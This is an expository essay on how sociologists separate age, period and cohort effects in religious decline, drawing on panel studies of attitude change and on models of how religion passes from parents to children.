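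In *Clarifying Hierarchical Age-Period-Cohort Models*, Reither, Land and colleagues (2015) defend the model, saying that it performs well when its basic assumptions hold and that, in a later test, Bell and Jones invented a process by borrowing effects from different equations. That may be a fair complaint about the test, but it doesn't help a researcher with real data determine whether the assumptions hold. Fosse and Winship add that the model typically shrinks the cohort slope to about zero, apparently because there are more cohorts than survey years, so a given slope requires more variation across cohorts. For the flat lines above, the model would therefore tend to favour the offsetting reading, whichever reading was true.

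In 1976 the sociologist Norval Glenn called separating the three effects a "futile quest". In 2005 he described the continued search for a mechanical technique as "one of the most bizarre instances in the history of science".

### Curves and bounds

Only the linear trends in age, period and cohort effects can't be separated, provided the effects simply add up. If attendance jumps in 1985 in every cohort and falls back by 1990, ageing can't be the reason, because the cohorts were all at different ages. Researchers can therefore identify bends and jumps in each effect, but not its overall slope. Bell and Jones show that curves can be confused too when the effects don't simply add up, for instance when ageing affects some cohorts differently from others.

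Some strong claims can be tested by checking for curvature. Fosse and Winship observe that analysts who leave out age, period or cohort set both its slope and its curvature to zero. They count Firebaugh among these analysts, along with Voas and Chaves. An analyst can check whether the curvature really is zero, and Fosse and Winship recommend always doing so.

For the slopes themselves, Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects*, propose stating an assumption openly and working out the range of answers it allows. With *a* + *p* = 0 and *c* − *a* = −0.4, some possible assumptions give these results:

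| Assumption about ageing | Period slope | Cohort slope |
|---|---|---|
| It never makes people more religious (*a* is 0 or less) | 0 or more | −0.4 or lower |
| It adds between 0 and 0.2 point a year | −0.2 to 0 | −0.4 to −0.2 |
| It adds between 0 and 0.4 point a year | −0.4 to 0 | −0.4 to 0 |

If ageing has no effect on religiosity, or reduces it, the cohort slope must be at least as steep as −0.4. If ageing may add as much as 0.4 point a year, the cohort slope could be zero. Disagreement about the cohort slope is therefore about how much more religious people become as they age. Readers can see and debate an assumption about this when it is stated, but not when it is hidden in an estimator.

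Bends in the data can narrow the range of possible slopes further. In their study of American homicide, Fosse and Winship assumed that the effect of age rises through adolescence and falls after young adulthood. Given the bends, only some slopes are compatible with that shape, and the resulting bounds were very narrow. When they also assumed that the period effect did not fall during the crack epidemic of the late 1980s, the bounds left almost a single answer.

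Researchers can also measure the causes directly. Winship and Harding showed in 2008 that the total effects of age, period and cohort can all be identified if researchers measure every process through which any one of the three works. For religion, that could mean measuring everything about people's upbringing through which their year of birth affects their faith, which would be hard to do.

### Is offsetting plausible?

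Voas and Chaves accept that the data alone can't exclude the offsetting reading. They prefer the cohort reading because they find it more plausible, but some of their arguments are better than others.

In Britain, each cohort's religiosity stayed level for three decades. One explanation is that people became more religious with age while period effects made them less so. The argument against this explanation is that it would be a strange coincidence for two strong effects to cancel for so long, and stranger still for this to happen in one country after another. If adults really become more religious with age, the argument goes, this should be visible somewhere.

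The argument about time is good, because ageing continues at the same pace every year and the effect of events would have to match it. The argument about countries is weaker, because people age everywhere and Western countries have shared many cultural changes, so a balance between ageing and events in one country would make a balance in another less surprising. The balance is also imperfect, since Voas and Chaves themselves found some decline within cohorts in New Zealand and Canada.

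Some researchers report ageing effects. Lois, in *Church Membership and Church Attendance across Time*, found that ageing counteracted secularization in Germany between 1980 and 2008. The Christian Century's *New study finds aging populations might counteract secularization* describes research in which ageing effects outweighed cohort effects on all nine measures of religiosity. These findings can't refute the cohort reading, because any estimate of ageing effects depends on an assumption about the slopes, but they make it harder to take the absence of ageing effects for granted.

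The cohort explanation also has a mechanism that is easy to understand, since a less religious childhood can produce a less religious adult, and younger cohorts do report less religious childhoods. Voas and Chaves argue that offsetting age and period effects would require each person to be caught in a permanent struggle between the pull of age and the pull of the times. But a cohort's average can also stay level without any such struggle, if some members start attending when they have children while others stop after a scandal.

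They also expect ageing to work through events such as marriage, parenthood and retirement, which would leave bumps in the lines. British affiliation shows no substantial bumps, but grouping people into ten-year cohorts and averaging surveys would blur them. For American attendance, Burge found the clearest rise with age in cohorts born from 1945 to 1969, and only a slight one in most earlier cohorts. An effect of ageing itself should appear in all of them, but the survey began in 1972, when people born in 1925 were already 47 and had been through many of the relevant events.

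Their strongest argument uses the gaps between cohorts. If ageing and period effects explained everything, cohorts born ten years apart would always differ by the same amount. In Britain the gaps vary, and the largest drops between cohorts came among people born after the Second World War. Suppose each cohort's line is flat and the gaps between four successive ten-year cohorts are 2, 7 and 3 points, an average of 4. The last two columns show what cohort effects would have to contribute if ageing added 0.4 or 0.2 points a year and period effects subtracted the same amount.

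| Cohorts compared | Observed difference | Left for cohort if ageing adds 0.4 | Left for cohort if ageing adds 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920s and 1930s | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| 1930s and 1940s | −7 | −3 | −5 |
| 1940s and 1950s | −3 | +1 | −1 |

With full offsetting, growing up later would have to make people more religious, then less, then more again, always by just enough to leave each cohort less religious than the one before. Voas and Chaves reasonably find this hard to believe. But with half as much offsetting, no cohort effect has to be positive, so this objection no longer applies. Unequal gaps between cohorts are therefore strong evidence against the claim that upbringing explains none of the difference, but much weaker evidence against the claim that ageing and period effects explain part of it.

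If no cohort's upbringing made it more religious than the one before, ageing in this example can add at most 0.2 point a year, and the cohort slope is −0.2 or steeper. At least half of the difference between cohorts is then a true cohort effect. These limits depend on the smallest gap between cohorts, however, and in an ordinary survey a gap of 2 points could easily be sampling error.

### American churchgoing

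The long debate over American church attendance shows that a plausible reading can be badly wrong. Chaves (1989), in *Secularization and Religious Revival*, analysed attendance from 1972 to 1986 on the stated assumption that ageing has no effect after 70. He found long-term decline among both Protestants and Catholics, and a revival among Protestants in the early 1980s. Firebaugh and Harley (1991), in *Trends in U.S. church attendance*, used data up to 1989 and instead attributed the pattern to ageing alone.

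On that reading, the period effect *p* and the cohort effect *c* are zero and the age effect *a* is positive, so older people attend more in every survey and each cohort's attendance rises as it ages. Attendance did rise within cohorts during the 1980s, but with only 17 years of data, a decade of revival was hard to distinguish from the normal effect of aging.

Later statistical models gave conflicting results. The sociologist Philip Schwadel published two analyses of attendance from the early 1970s to 2006. In 2010 he found strong ageing effects, a modest period decline in the 1990s and no substantial differences between cohorts. In 2011 he concluded that attendance had declined moderately and that the decline was "predominantly due to differences across cohorts". He had changed methods between the two. The 2010 article used the cross-classified multilevel model, which tends to flatten the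 cohort slope, and the 2011 article used the intrinsic estimator, which he believed to be unbiased. Like the 2010 article, *Declines in American Adults' Religious Participation and Beliefs, 1972–2014* used a hierarchical model and attributed the decline mainly to period.

More years of data can't solve the identification problem, but they did change the conclusion about ageing. They can test the claim that ageing explains everything, which is much narrower than the claim that it plays some part. If ageing explained everything, people in their twenties would attend services as often now as people in their twenties did fifty years ago. But in *The Generational Collapse Of American Religion*, Burge reports that the share of Americans aged 18 to 29 who attended less than once a year rose from 19 percent in 1972 to almost half in 2024. Comparing people of the same age at different dates measures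 *p* + *c*, which is negative here, so at least one of those slopes must be negative. Voas and Chaves also found that cohorts hardly changed after 1988, whereas the ageing account required them to keep rising.

Ageing combined with a steady period decline would still fit the data. According to Burge, the gap in weekly attendance between the over-75s and the under-30s was about 20 points in 1972 and 23 in 2024, or roughly 0.4 point per year of age. Either *a*, −*c* or a mix of the two could produce that gap, and the case for *c* rests on the plausibility arguments. Chaves's 1989 conclusion, that a revival interrupted a long decline, has held up better than its rivals, though it was based on less data than any of them. He also co-authored the later study that supports it, so the confirmation is not independent.

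## Following the same people: how often adults change

Repeated cross-sections show how much a cohort has changed, but only a panel survey can show which of its members changed. A panel with three or more waves (rounds of questions) can also show whether people who left religion stayed away.

### Random error looks like change

Careless or uncertain answers do little harm to an average, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. They do much more harm when a researcher compares one person's answers over time. Suppose that 1,000 people never change their religion, but that in every wave each has a one-in-ten chance of giving the wrong answer, perhaps by ticking the wrong box or because they aren't sure whether they count as religious. Between any two waves, about 180 people will switch answers (2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 1,000), so 18 percent would appear to have changed religion. As many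 people would seem to join religion as to leave it, so the error inflates gross change but hardly affects net change.

A third wave helps separate lasting change from error. About half of the 180 gave their wrong answer in the first wave and half in the second, so in the third wave about 90 will repeat their new answer and 90 will go back to their old one. If the 180 had changed for good and made no errors, all of them would repeat the new answer. Lasting change is therefore visible when more than half of the people who switched repeat their new answer.

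Even with three waves, researchers still can't distinguish errors from real but short-lived changes. A man who quarrels with his minister, stops attending before the second wave and returns before the third gives the same three answers as a man who ticked the wrong box in the second.

### Two models of how adults answer

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey 2020) uses this reasoning in a test that compares two models of how someone answers the same question every few years.

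In the active updating model, people start from their last answer and add whatever has influenced them since:

answer now = previous answer + new influences

Any later change starts from the revised answer, so the person keeps that answer until something else changes their mind. Someone who comes to approve of working mothers after getting to know several will still approve two years later.

In the settled dispositions model, each person has a baseline from before the study began:

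answer now = baseline + temporary influences

In the settled dispositions model, temporary influences can be large and affect everyone at once, but people return to their baselines afterwards. Theories of cohort replacement depend on something close to this model, because a cohort can't hold distinctive views for decades if its members keep revising them. Theories in which adults adopt their friends' opinions depend on active updating instead. A "settled" disposition need not be firmly held, since the model also fits people who have no real opinion and answer more or less at random, whose changes don't last.

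Kiley and Vaisey combined the two models in one equation:

expected answer in wave 3 = α + φβ × (answer in wave 2) + (1 − φ)β × (answer in wave 1)

The parameter φ is the weight on the more recent of the two earlier answers. If people only fluctuate around a baseline, the two answers are equally informative and φ is 0.5. If people update and make no errors, the first answer adds no information once the second is known, and φ is 1. The parameter β measures how well the two answers together predict the third, from 0 for random answers to nearly 1 for very consistent ones. The constant α accounts for any shift that everyone shares.

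If someone answers 2 and then 4 on a seven-point scale, and α is 0 and β is 1, active updating predicts a third answer of 4. Settled dispositions predict 3, the average of the first two. When φ is 0.6, the prediction is 3.2.

### The General Social Survey panels

Between 2006 and 2014 the General Social Survey ran three panels, each interviewing one group of American adults three times over four years. Kiley and Vaisey applied their equation to 183 items, including party identification, churchgoing, abortion, trust and gun ownership. For 75 items, about 40 percent, a model with φ fixed at 0.5 was preferable, so there was no evidence of lasting change. The other 108 items showed some evidence of it, but most of the 183 estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6.

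One item asks whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Its φ of 0.62 is higher than that of three-quarters of the items. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two waves, and 147 of those kept the new answer in the third. Chance alone would lead about 129 to do so, so Kiley and Vaisey count roughly 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, as evidence of lasting change. The same method gives less than 1 percent for most items and no more than 5 percent for any.

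That count is probably too low, because it assumes that all 257 could have been temporary changers. The 110 who went back to their old answer were temporary changers, and about as many other temporary changers should have kept the new answer by chance. That leaves 147 − 110 = 37 people who changed for good, or 1.6 percent. Lasting change in two years is still rare, but twice as common as the published figure implies.

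A φ near 0.5 is also weaker evidence for fixed baselines than it looks. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that measurement error pulls φ towards 0.5, and the pull can be strong. Suppose that everyone follows the active updating model. Let *q* be the variance that lasting changes add between waves and *e* the variance due to error, both as fractions of the variance in people's true positions at the start. The equation then gives

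φ = (*q* + *e* + *qe*) / (*q* + 2*e* + *qe*)

With *q* at 0.05 and *e* at 0.2, φ is 0.57, even though nobody in this population has a fixed baseline. Estimates between 0.5 and 0.6 therefore show that lasting change over two years is small compared with the noise, not that most people would return to the same position for the rest of their lives.

### Which answers did change for good

Most of the items with clear lasting change had some outside support or cause. People who start going to church or to a bar make friends there, which gives them a reason to continue. A gun stays in the house until its owner gets rid of it. Changes of party lasted better than changes of ideology. Changing party can involve changing one's public registration, whereas a person can become more conservative without telling anybody. Religious activity was one of only two groups of items with a median φ above 0.6.

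The other was public spending, where the thing people were judging may have changed. The same problem affects the item with the highest φ, confidence in the leadership of the executive branch. In the 2008–12 panel, Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between the first two waves, and φ was 0.95. In the 2010–14 panel, with Obama in office throughout, it was 0.57. A Democrat could lack confidence in Bush and then have confidence in Obama without changing any conviction.

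Gay rights is the clearest case of adults changing their opinions. All six items on the subject showed lasting change, during a period when leading Democrats and some leading Republicans came out in favour of same-sex marriage.

Kiley and Vaisey also tested whether younger adults changed more, trying every cut-off age from 20 to 45. Of the 108 items with some lasting change, 86 showed no consistent age difference. Younger adults changed more on 14 of the others, and older adults changed more on eight, including how often people took part in religious activities. For ideology (whether people call themselves liberal or conservative) and trust in others, there was no evidence of lasting change after age 30, which fits the idea of impressionable years. Lasting changes of party occurred at all ages.

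### A second test on the same data

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the comparison with a structural equation model. This type of model tries to reproduce the averages, variances and correlations of all three waves at once, whereas the 2020 equation only predicts the third wave. In simplified form:

answer now = average for the wave + ρ × previous answer + personal baseline + error

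If people's dispositions are settled, ρ is zero. Vaisey and Kiley fitted two models with ρ at zero and four that allowed active updating, then compared the best of each kind using a score that improves with fit and worsens with complexity. They treated the three panels separately, so the 183 questions produced 536 sets of data. The settled dispositions model scored better in 71 percent of them and the active updating model in 16 percent, and the rest were inconclusive.

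Of the 176 questions asked in all three panels, 69 had results favouring settled dispositions in every panel. Only three had results favouring updating in every panel: reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method, because guns are objects that people keep. Religious behaviour had the largest share of results favouring updating, at 50 percent.

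These results look much more favourable to settled dispositions than the 2020 results, but part of the difference comes from splitting the sample. If 1 or 2 percent of people change for good, a single panel may contain too few of them to detect. Vaisey and Kiley make this point about churchgoing, prayer and party identification, which favoured updating in some panels but not in others. For 58 questions, each model fit better in at least one panel. The second test confirms that lasting change is hard to find in four years, but it is not independent evidence because it uses the same respondents as the first.

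### Longer panels

Four years may be too short. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used six panels from Australia, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States, with 428 measures and between 3 and 36 years of data. He argued that early experience strongly shapes people but that they continue to adapt as they marry, have children, change jobs and retire. In his "life course adaption model", each person has their own starting level and a straight-line trend that can rise, fall or stay flat.

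The adaption model was best for 297 of the 428 measures and settled dispositions for 112. Strict active updating, in which only the last answer matters, was never best. Lersch concluded that people change persistently through life, but that the changes are small compared with the stable differences between people. Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues report in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that the average change was about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years. They also point out that Lersch did not measure life transitions directly. An upward slope after age 30 shows that someone changed, but the cause could be a marriage, a new government or a local scandal.

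In *Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations*, Keskintürk (2024) tested whether political views change with six transitions, namely marriage, first parenthood, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement. He used 40 political measures from four panels in Germany, Switzerland and Britain, and compared people who went through a transition with similar people who did not over the same years. If newlyweds moved three points to the right while comparable single people moved two, the estimated effect of marriage would be one point.

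The median effect was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only seven of the 240 estimates exceeded 0.05. Starting work was the main exception. It moved some attitudes to immigration by 0.08 to 0.10, usually in a conservative direction, and reduced trust in other people. These effects were concentrated among people less interested in politics.

Keskintürk's results make life transitions an unlikely explanation for most political change in adulthood. They don't contradict Lersch's finding that people change, since the changes could have other causes. They also don't show whether life transitions change people's religion or party, because the 40 measures covered political beliefs and preferences, and Keskintürk deliberately left out party sympathy and voting.

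### How much people change

Edelmann and colleagues, who include both Kiley and Vaisey, propose measuring how much people change compared with how much they already differ from one another. They argue that the dispute had been about the wrong question, because in a large enough sample observed for long enough, somebody will change on almost anything. Counting the items with "some change" therefore partly measures sample size and panel length.

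Starting from Lersch's individual lines, they divide the variation in answers into three parts. *V(D)* is the share due to stable differences between people, measured at the middle of each person's time in the panel. *V(C)* is the additional share explained by the slopes of their lines. The remainder is error and short-term fluctuation. Their measure is

ω = *V(C)* / (*V(C)* + *V(D)*)

An ω of 0.10 means that lasting change during the panel accounts for a tenth of the variation that is not noise. Across 609 items from seven surveys, the median ω was 0.094 and the highest was 0.26. Noise typically accounted for 22 to 37 percent of all variation and lasting change for 3 to 8 percent. A later version of *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, with 610 items, reaches the same broad conclusion.

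Stable differences include the effects of everything that happened before the panel began. For a 60-year-old, that means childhood and forty years of adult life, so a low ω does not by itself show that people finish changing when they are young. When Edelmann and colleagues added another wave of data on the same questions, ω usually rose.

ω can't support their further conclusion that much cultural change in society must come from cohort replacement. If everyone moved 0.3 standard deviations in the same direction during a panel with three evenly spaced waves, an evenly divided public could become a 62 percent majority. Yet ω would be only about 0.015, because people would still differ from one another far more than they had moved. Americans' support for same-sex marriage did rise too fast in these years for replacement alone to explain, and ω for that question was 0.05, below the survey's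 average of 0.073.

### Party and religion

The next table gives Edelmann and colleagues' estimates for several measures of party and religion. The three middle columns show rounded percentages of all variation in the answers.

| Measure | Survey | Stable differences | Lasting change | Noise | ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party identification | US General Social Survey | 88 | 6 | 5 | 0.07 |
| Affinity with the Conservatives | British Household Panel | 88 | 4 | 8 | 0.05 |
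| Affinity with Labour | British Household Panel | 85 | 4 | 11 | 0.05 |
| Affinity with the Liberal Democrats | British Household Panel | 72 | 7 | 21 | 0.08 |
| Attendance at services | US General Social Survey | 85 | 8 | 7 | 0.08 |
| Frequency of prayer | US General Social Survey | 86 | 7 | 7 | 0.08 |
| Catholic affiliation, 2005–09 | US Panel Study of Income Dynamics | 89 | 6 | 5 | 0.07 |
| Protestant affiliation, 2011–15 | US Panel Study of Income Dynamics | 83 | 10 | 7 | 0.11 |

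Party and religion are among the most stable things these surveys measure, and people report them with little error. The British figures are especially striking because that panel ran from 1991 to 2008. Supporters of the Liberal Democrats, a smaller party, were less consistent than supporters of the other two parties.

Kiley and Vaisey found more lasting change in party identification than in any other political item. This is compatible with few people switching, because their φ measures whether changes last, not how common they are. If 2 percent of adults switched party every two years and never went back, while everyone else always gave the same answer, φ would be close to 1. Together, the two results suggest that few adults change party within a few years, but that those who do usually stick with the change. Churchgoing has a similar pattern.

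The classic *Partisan Hearts and Minds* (2002), by Donald Green, Bradley Palmquist and Eric Schickler, treats party as a social identity. According to Kiley and Vaisey, it argues that people choose a party to match their social groups and then bring their ideology into line with it. Kiley and Vaisey think ideology usually comes first, because changes of party lasted and changes of ideology after 30 did not. The evidence for this is thin, since the ω for ideology in the same survey is 0.08, slightly above that for party, and neither measure shows which change came first.

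Edelmann and colleagues found that lasting change accounted for more of the variation among people without a college degree than among graduates on over 80 percent of the General Social Survey items, including party identification. For ideology, ω was almost four times as high among those without a degree. They suggest that college may settle people's opinions, though the two groups also differ in age and class.

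Because ω relies on fitting a straight line to each person's answers, it could miss important religious changes that later reverse. Someone who stops attending church at 22 and returns at 35 has made two changes, each lasting years. Over a long panel, the line through that person's answers might be almost flat, and the calculation would count most of the movement as noise.

### What a short panel can and cannot rule out

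With a three-wave panel, researchers can rule out that ordinary adults are constantly converting. Two waves are not enough, because most people who switch answers either made an error or soon switch back. Kiley (2021), in *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, examined 544 items from ten panels and found that attitudes that were stable on average over the long term were often very unstable in the short term.

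A four-year panel can't rule out a slow drift away from religion that is large enough to matter. If 1 percent of adults left religion for good every two years and nobody joined, the religious share would fall by half a point a year. Replacement lowers the Christian share of American adults by a little under 0.6 point a year. Defection at a rate the panel could easily miss might therefore contribute almost as much to the decline as replacement does. Over fifty years of adult life, it could affect up to a quarter of a cohort.

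The model can also miss changes that everyone shares. Kiley and Vaisey found little lasting individual change on legalizing marijuana and concluded that cohort replacement mainly explained the trend. But support rose faster than replacement alone can produce. These findings probably conflict because α absorbs movement in a common direction, so φ can stay near 0.5 while most people move the same way. Anyone using such a panel to explain a trend should look at the change in the average as well as φ.

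How much change a panel finds also depends on the years it covers. A panel that ended in 2008 would have missed most of the change on gay rights, and no four-year panel could cover the decades over which white Southerners changed party. Adult panels also start at age 18, so they may miss much of the change that happens between 13 and 25.

Finally, the people who remain in a panel may not be typical. Kiley and Vaisey used only respondents who answered in all three waves, with weights to correct for dropout. But people may often leave their church when they divorce or move to another city, and the survey may lose touch with them for the same reason. If so, the weights may not fully correct for their absence, and the panel would then underestimate how many adults leave.

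## Change before adulthood: family, peers and the surrounding culture

A girl who gives up her family's religion at 15 adds to cohort replacement in a survey that records only adults' current religion, but she counts as a defector if the survey also records the religion she grew up in. When many people leave that young, the choice of question can change whether researchers attribute a trend mainly to replacement or to defection.

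### How the starting age changes the verdict

In these invented cohorts, everyone who leaves religion does so before 20. The figures are percentages.

| Born | Grew up religious | Religious at 20 and at every later age |
|---|---|---|
| 1930s | 90 | 80 |
| 1950s | 90 | 65 |
| 1970s | 90 | 50 |

Answers to the upbringing question show that all three cohorts had the same upbringing and that 10, 25 and 40 of every 100 people, respectively, gave up their childhood religion, so defection explains the whole decline. Because they left before adulthood, each cohort's line is flat in a plot of adults, and a researcher who used only that plot would conclude that replacement explains the whole decline. The lines are far apart because more people left in each successive cohort.

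Britain seems to fit this pattern. Voas and Chaves found that religiosity within each British birth cohort stayed nearly constant over time, and a report quoted by Church Times (2019) concludes that the country is becoming more secular "not because adults are losing their religion" but because unaffiliated young people are replacing older Christians. Yet The Catholic Herald's *Nearly half of Christian Britons leave childhood denomination* (2026) describes a Pew survey in which 51 percent of Britons said they grew up Protestant and only 31 percent still were, so about two in five of those raised Protestant had left. These findings are compatible if most of those who left did so before or soon after they became adults.

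Pew Research Center's *Modeling the Future of Religion in America* attributes the American religious decline largely to adults switching out of their childhood religion, while another Pew publication, Smith's *Religion Holds Steady in America* (2025), attributes it largely to "generational shifts". For its projections, *Modeling the Future* treats a religion as transmitted if the child still identifies with it in early adolescence, and looks for the main burst of switching between ages 15 and 29. A girl who left her religion at 13 would therefore count as a failure of transmission, but if she left at 16 she would count as having switched.

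Questions about upbringing also have problems. The Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children follows English children born in the early 1990s. *Details of exposure during childhood of the original children* gives two estimates of how many grew up with no faith. Their parents' answers when the children were nine implied 5.2 percent. Their own answers at 27 implied 55.6 percent, but that estimate includes only people who said they still had the faith, or lack of one, they grew up with, so it leaves out those who had left. *Spiritual and religious beliefs and behaviour* found that 65.4 percent reported no religion at 27 or 28. The rise since childhood was about 60 percentage points by the first estimate and about 10 by the second.

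In *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?*, Alper, Tevington and colleagues (2025) found that 84 percent of Americans who recalled mostly positive childhood experiences of their religion still belonged to it, compared with 24 percent of those who recalled mostly negative ones. They point out that bad experiences may drive people away, but people who leave may also come to remember their childhood less fondly.

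### When people leave

Among Americans who grew up in a religion and now have none, 53 percent told Alper and colleagues that they had left before turning 18, and another 36 percent before 30. Roughly half therefore left too early for a survey of adults to observe the change as it happened. These figures somewhat overstate the share who leave early, because young respondents have not yet had time to leave late in life, but even among people over 65, most of those who left had done so by 30.

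The age at which people leave a religion also depends on whether leaving means no longer identifying with it or no longer attending services. The Catholic magazine *America* cites a 2018 study in which young former Catholics had stopped identifying as Catholic at a median age of 13, long before they stopped going to church.

Lyman Stone, a demographer writing for the Institute for Family Studies, argues that virtually all of America's religious decline happens before 22. He uses three sources on young people:

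- Monitoring the Future, a repeated survey of American school pupils. In each birth cohort, about 5 to 9 percent shift to calling religion "not at all important" between 8th and 10th grade (roughly ages 13 to 16). In 2021, almost a quarter of 8th graders already gave that answer.
- A 2019 Pew survey of teenagers and their parents. Many more 15-year-olds than 13-year-olds said religion was not at all important to them. Only 10 to 15 percent of parents said this of their child, whatever the child's age.
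- The National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997, a panel of people born in the early to mid-1980s. About 12 percent had no religion at 13, 17 percent at 17, and 21 to 23 percent at 21, after which the share hardly changed. Only 7 percent of parents had reported raising their child without religion.

In the 1997 panel, the unaffiliated share rises by about 15 points between the parents' reports and age 21. About ten of those points come before the end of school, so they would appear in an adult survey as a difference between cohorts. The first five are doubtful evidence of change, because a mother who says she is raising her son Lutheran and a 13-year-old son who says he has no religion may have disagreed for years.

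Other evidence suggests that more of the change happens after 18. In 2007, 52 percent of the youngest adults attended services at least monthly, close to the 49 percent among slightly older adults. Smith reports that by 2014 attendance had fallen in both groups, and the younger group had dropped clearly below the older. The next cohort also fell behind the one before it. In 2014, adults born from 1992 to 1996 were 5 points more likely to attend monthly than those born from 1984 to 1991, but by 2023–24 they were 3 points less likely. Pew's change of survey method does not affect this comparison, because each gap is measured within a single survey.

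Smith suggests that many of the youngest adults still live with their parents and follow the family's customs. On prayer and belief in God, by contrast, the youngest adults started slightly below their elders and stayed there. This difference may explain part of the disagreement with Stone, whose evidence that adults hardly change comes from a question about believing in God without doubt. A student may lose that belief at 14, keep going to church until she leaves home at 19, and tell a survey that she has no religion at 23.

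The National Study of Youth and Religion surveyed over 1,300 Americans born in the late 1980s in four waves from 2003 to 2013, before and after they turned 18. Landon Schnabel and colleagues analysed the data in *Breaking Free of the Iron Cage* (2025). Dolan (2025) reports in *Millennials are abandoning organized religion. A new study provides insight into why* that affiliation fell from nearly 89 percent to 60 percent and belief in God from about 83 percent to 66 percent. Over 80 percent attended services at least occasionally at the start, but nearly 60 percent never did at the end. An earlier report from the study had found that most of the teenagers were religiously stable and a significant minority had shifted slightly away from religion, so much of the fall probably came after the mid-teens.

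The unaffiliated share rose by about 29 points in this panel, nearly three times the rise between 13 and 21 in the 1997 panel. The gap may reflect the studies' different questions and age ranges, but people born a few years later may also actually have left in larger numbers. Because Schnabel and colleagues followed only one cohort, they can't separate the effect of growing up from the effect of living through those ten years.

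### Fewer children raised in the faith, or fewer who keep it

A gap between cohorts can arise because fewer children grew up religious or because fewer of those children stayed religious. Both enter a simple formula:

religious share = (share who grew up religious × share of them who still are) + (share who grew up without religion × share of them who joined one)

Most of the figures for the United States come from Alper and colleagues. Among people who grew up in a religion, 85 percent of those aged 65 and over now have one, whether the same or another, compared with 65 percent of those under 30. Among people who grew up without religion, 46 percent of the older group and 20 percent of the younger now have one. An assumption that 95 percent of the older group and 80 percent of the younger grew up in a religion is consistent with the figure of 86 percent for all adults.

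| | Grew up religious | Of these, still religious | Of the rest, joined | Religious share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 and over | 95 | 85 | 46 | 83 |
| Under 30 | 80 | 65 | 20 | 56 |
| Younger upbringing, older behaviour | 80 | 85 | 46 | 77 |
| Older upbringing, younger behaviour | 95 | 65 | 20 | 63 |

The difference in upbringing alone would produce 6 points of the 27-point gap, and the difference in keeping or joining a religion alone would produce 20. The remaining point arises because the two reinforce each other. On these assumptions, weaker retention matters much more than fewer religious childhoods. The younger group also has more years ahead in which to leave or join a religion.

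Comparing people at the same age gives a similar impression. *Modeling the Future* reports that, among General Social Survey respondents raised Christian, roughly 90 percent of those born in the 1960s were still Christian at 30, compared with under 85 percent of those born in the 1970s and about 80 percent of those born in the 1980s.

But people who "grew up religious" had very different childhoods. Pew Research Center found that 63 percent of parents with grown children said those children had attended services at least monthly, compared with 43 percent of parents whose children are under 18. *The Decline of Religion in American Family Life*, from the Survey Center on American Life, found that 24 percent of young adults and 11 percent of seniors said their family never celebrated religious holidays when they were growing up.

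Overall retention can fall when children are raised less religiously, even if no type of home becomes worse at passing on its religion. Alper and colleagues found that 82 percent of people from highly religious households kept their childhood religion, compared with 47 percent of those raised in a religion in the least religious households. If half the children come from each type of home, overall retention is about 65 percent. If only a quarter come from highly religious homes, it is about 56 percent. The formula would count this drop entirely as weaker retention, although the cause is the change in upbringing.

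### From parents to the next generation

People who leave religion become parents, so a loss in one generation reduces the number of religious homes in the next. A recursion, a formula whose result becomes the starting point for its next round, can follow this:

religious share of the next generation = b₂ × p₂ + b₁ × p₁ + b₀ × p₀

Here p₂, p₁ and p₀ are the shares of children with two, one or no religious parents, and each b is the chance that a child in the corresponding group becomes a religious adult.

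For Britain, Voas and Crockett (2005), in *Religion in Britain*, estimated that parents successfully pass on only about half of their religiosity, while children almost always inherit the absence of religion. In round numbers, this gives chances of 50 percent with two religious parents, 25 percent with one and zero with none. Suppose that 80 percent of parents are religious at the start and that couples are somewhat alike. Out of every 100 children:

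| Generation of children | Two religious parents | One | None | Become religious adults | Non-religious, but had a religious parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Second | 30 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Third | 12 | 16 | 72 | 10 | 18 |

The religious share halves in every generation. The number of people who had a religious parent but are not religious themselves also falls, from 50 to 18, although parents remain just as likely to pass on their religion. By the third generation, most non-religious adults never had a religion to leave. A survey at that point would find few defectors, even though defection started the decline.

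The religious share can level off above zero. If 4 percent of children with no religious parents became religious, and 27 percent of those with one religious parent, the share would fall from 80 percent to 41, 23 and then 14 percent over three generations, and eventually level off at about 7 percent. Such small conversion rates have little effect at first, but they determine the level at which the share stops falling.

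Marriage between religious and non-religious people makes no difference in these examples, because the effect of having one religious parent is set exactly halfway between that of having two and having none. Christianity Today (2016) reports older American figures in which 14 percent of people with Protestant parents were unaffiliated, as were 34 percent of those with one Protestant and one unaffiliated parent. Of those with unaffiliated parents, 28 percent had become Protestant. If the chances of being religious with two, one and no religious parents were 86, 66 and 28 percent, the first generation in the table would have been 76 percent religious instead of 40. Mixed marriages would have slightly raised the total, because the chance with one religious parent is more than halfway from the lowest to the highest. However, these figures combine adults of all ages, and the rates among Americans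 under 30 are much less favourable to religion.

The recursion leaves out migration and differences in family size, and assumes that parents keep the religion, or lack of one, that they had when their children were young. It also treats the chances as fixed, though the surrounding society may determine them.

### Parents, other adults and peers

It would be natural to conclude that parents who pass on only half their religion have lost influence. Storm and Voas (2012), in *The Intergenerational Transmission of Religious Service Attendance*, tested this with a 2008 survey of nearly 60,000 people in 40 countries. Respondents reported how often they attended services and how often their parents had done so when they were children. The results come close to a straight line:

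child's attendance = *k* + *s* × parents' attendance

The slope *s* measures how much difference parents make, and *k* is the part that does not depend on them. Storm and Voas found that parents and national culture were almost equally important, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.5. On their 0-to-10 attendance scale, parents averaged 4.56 and respondents 3.66, so *k* was about 1.4. Attendance would have held steady if *k* had been about 2.3.

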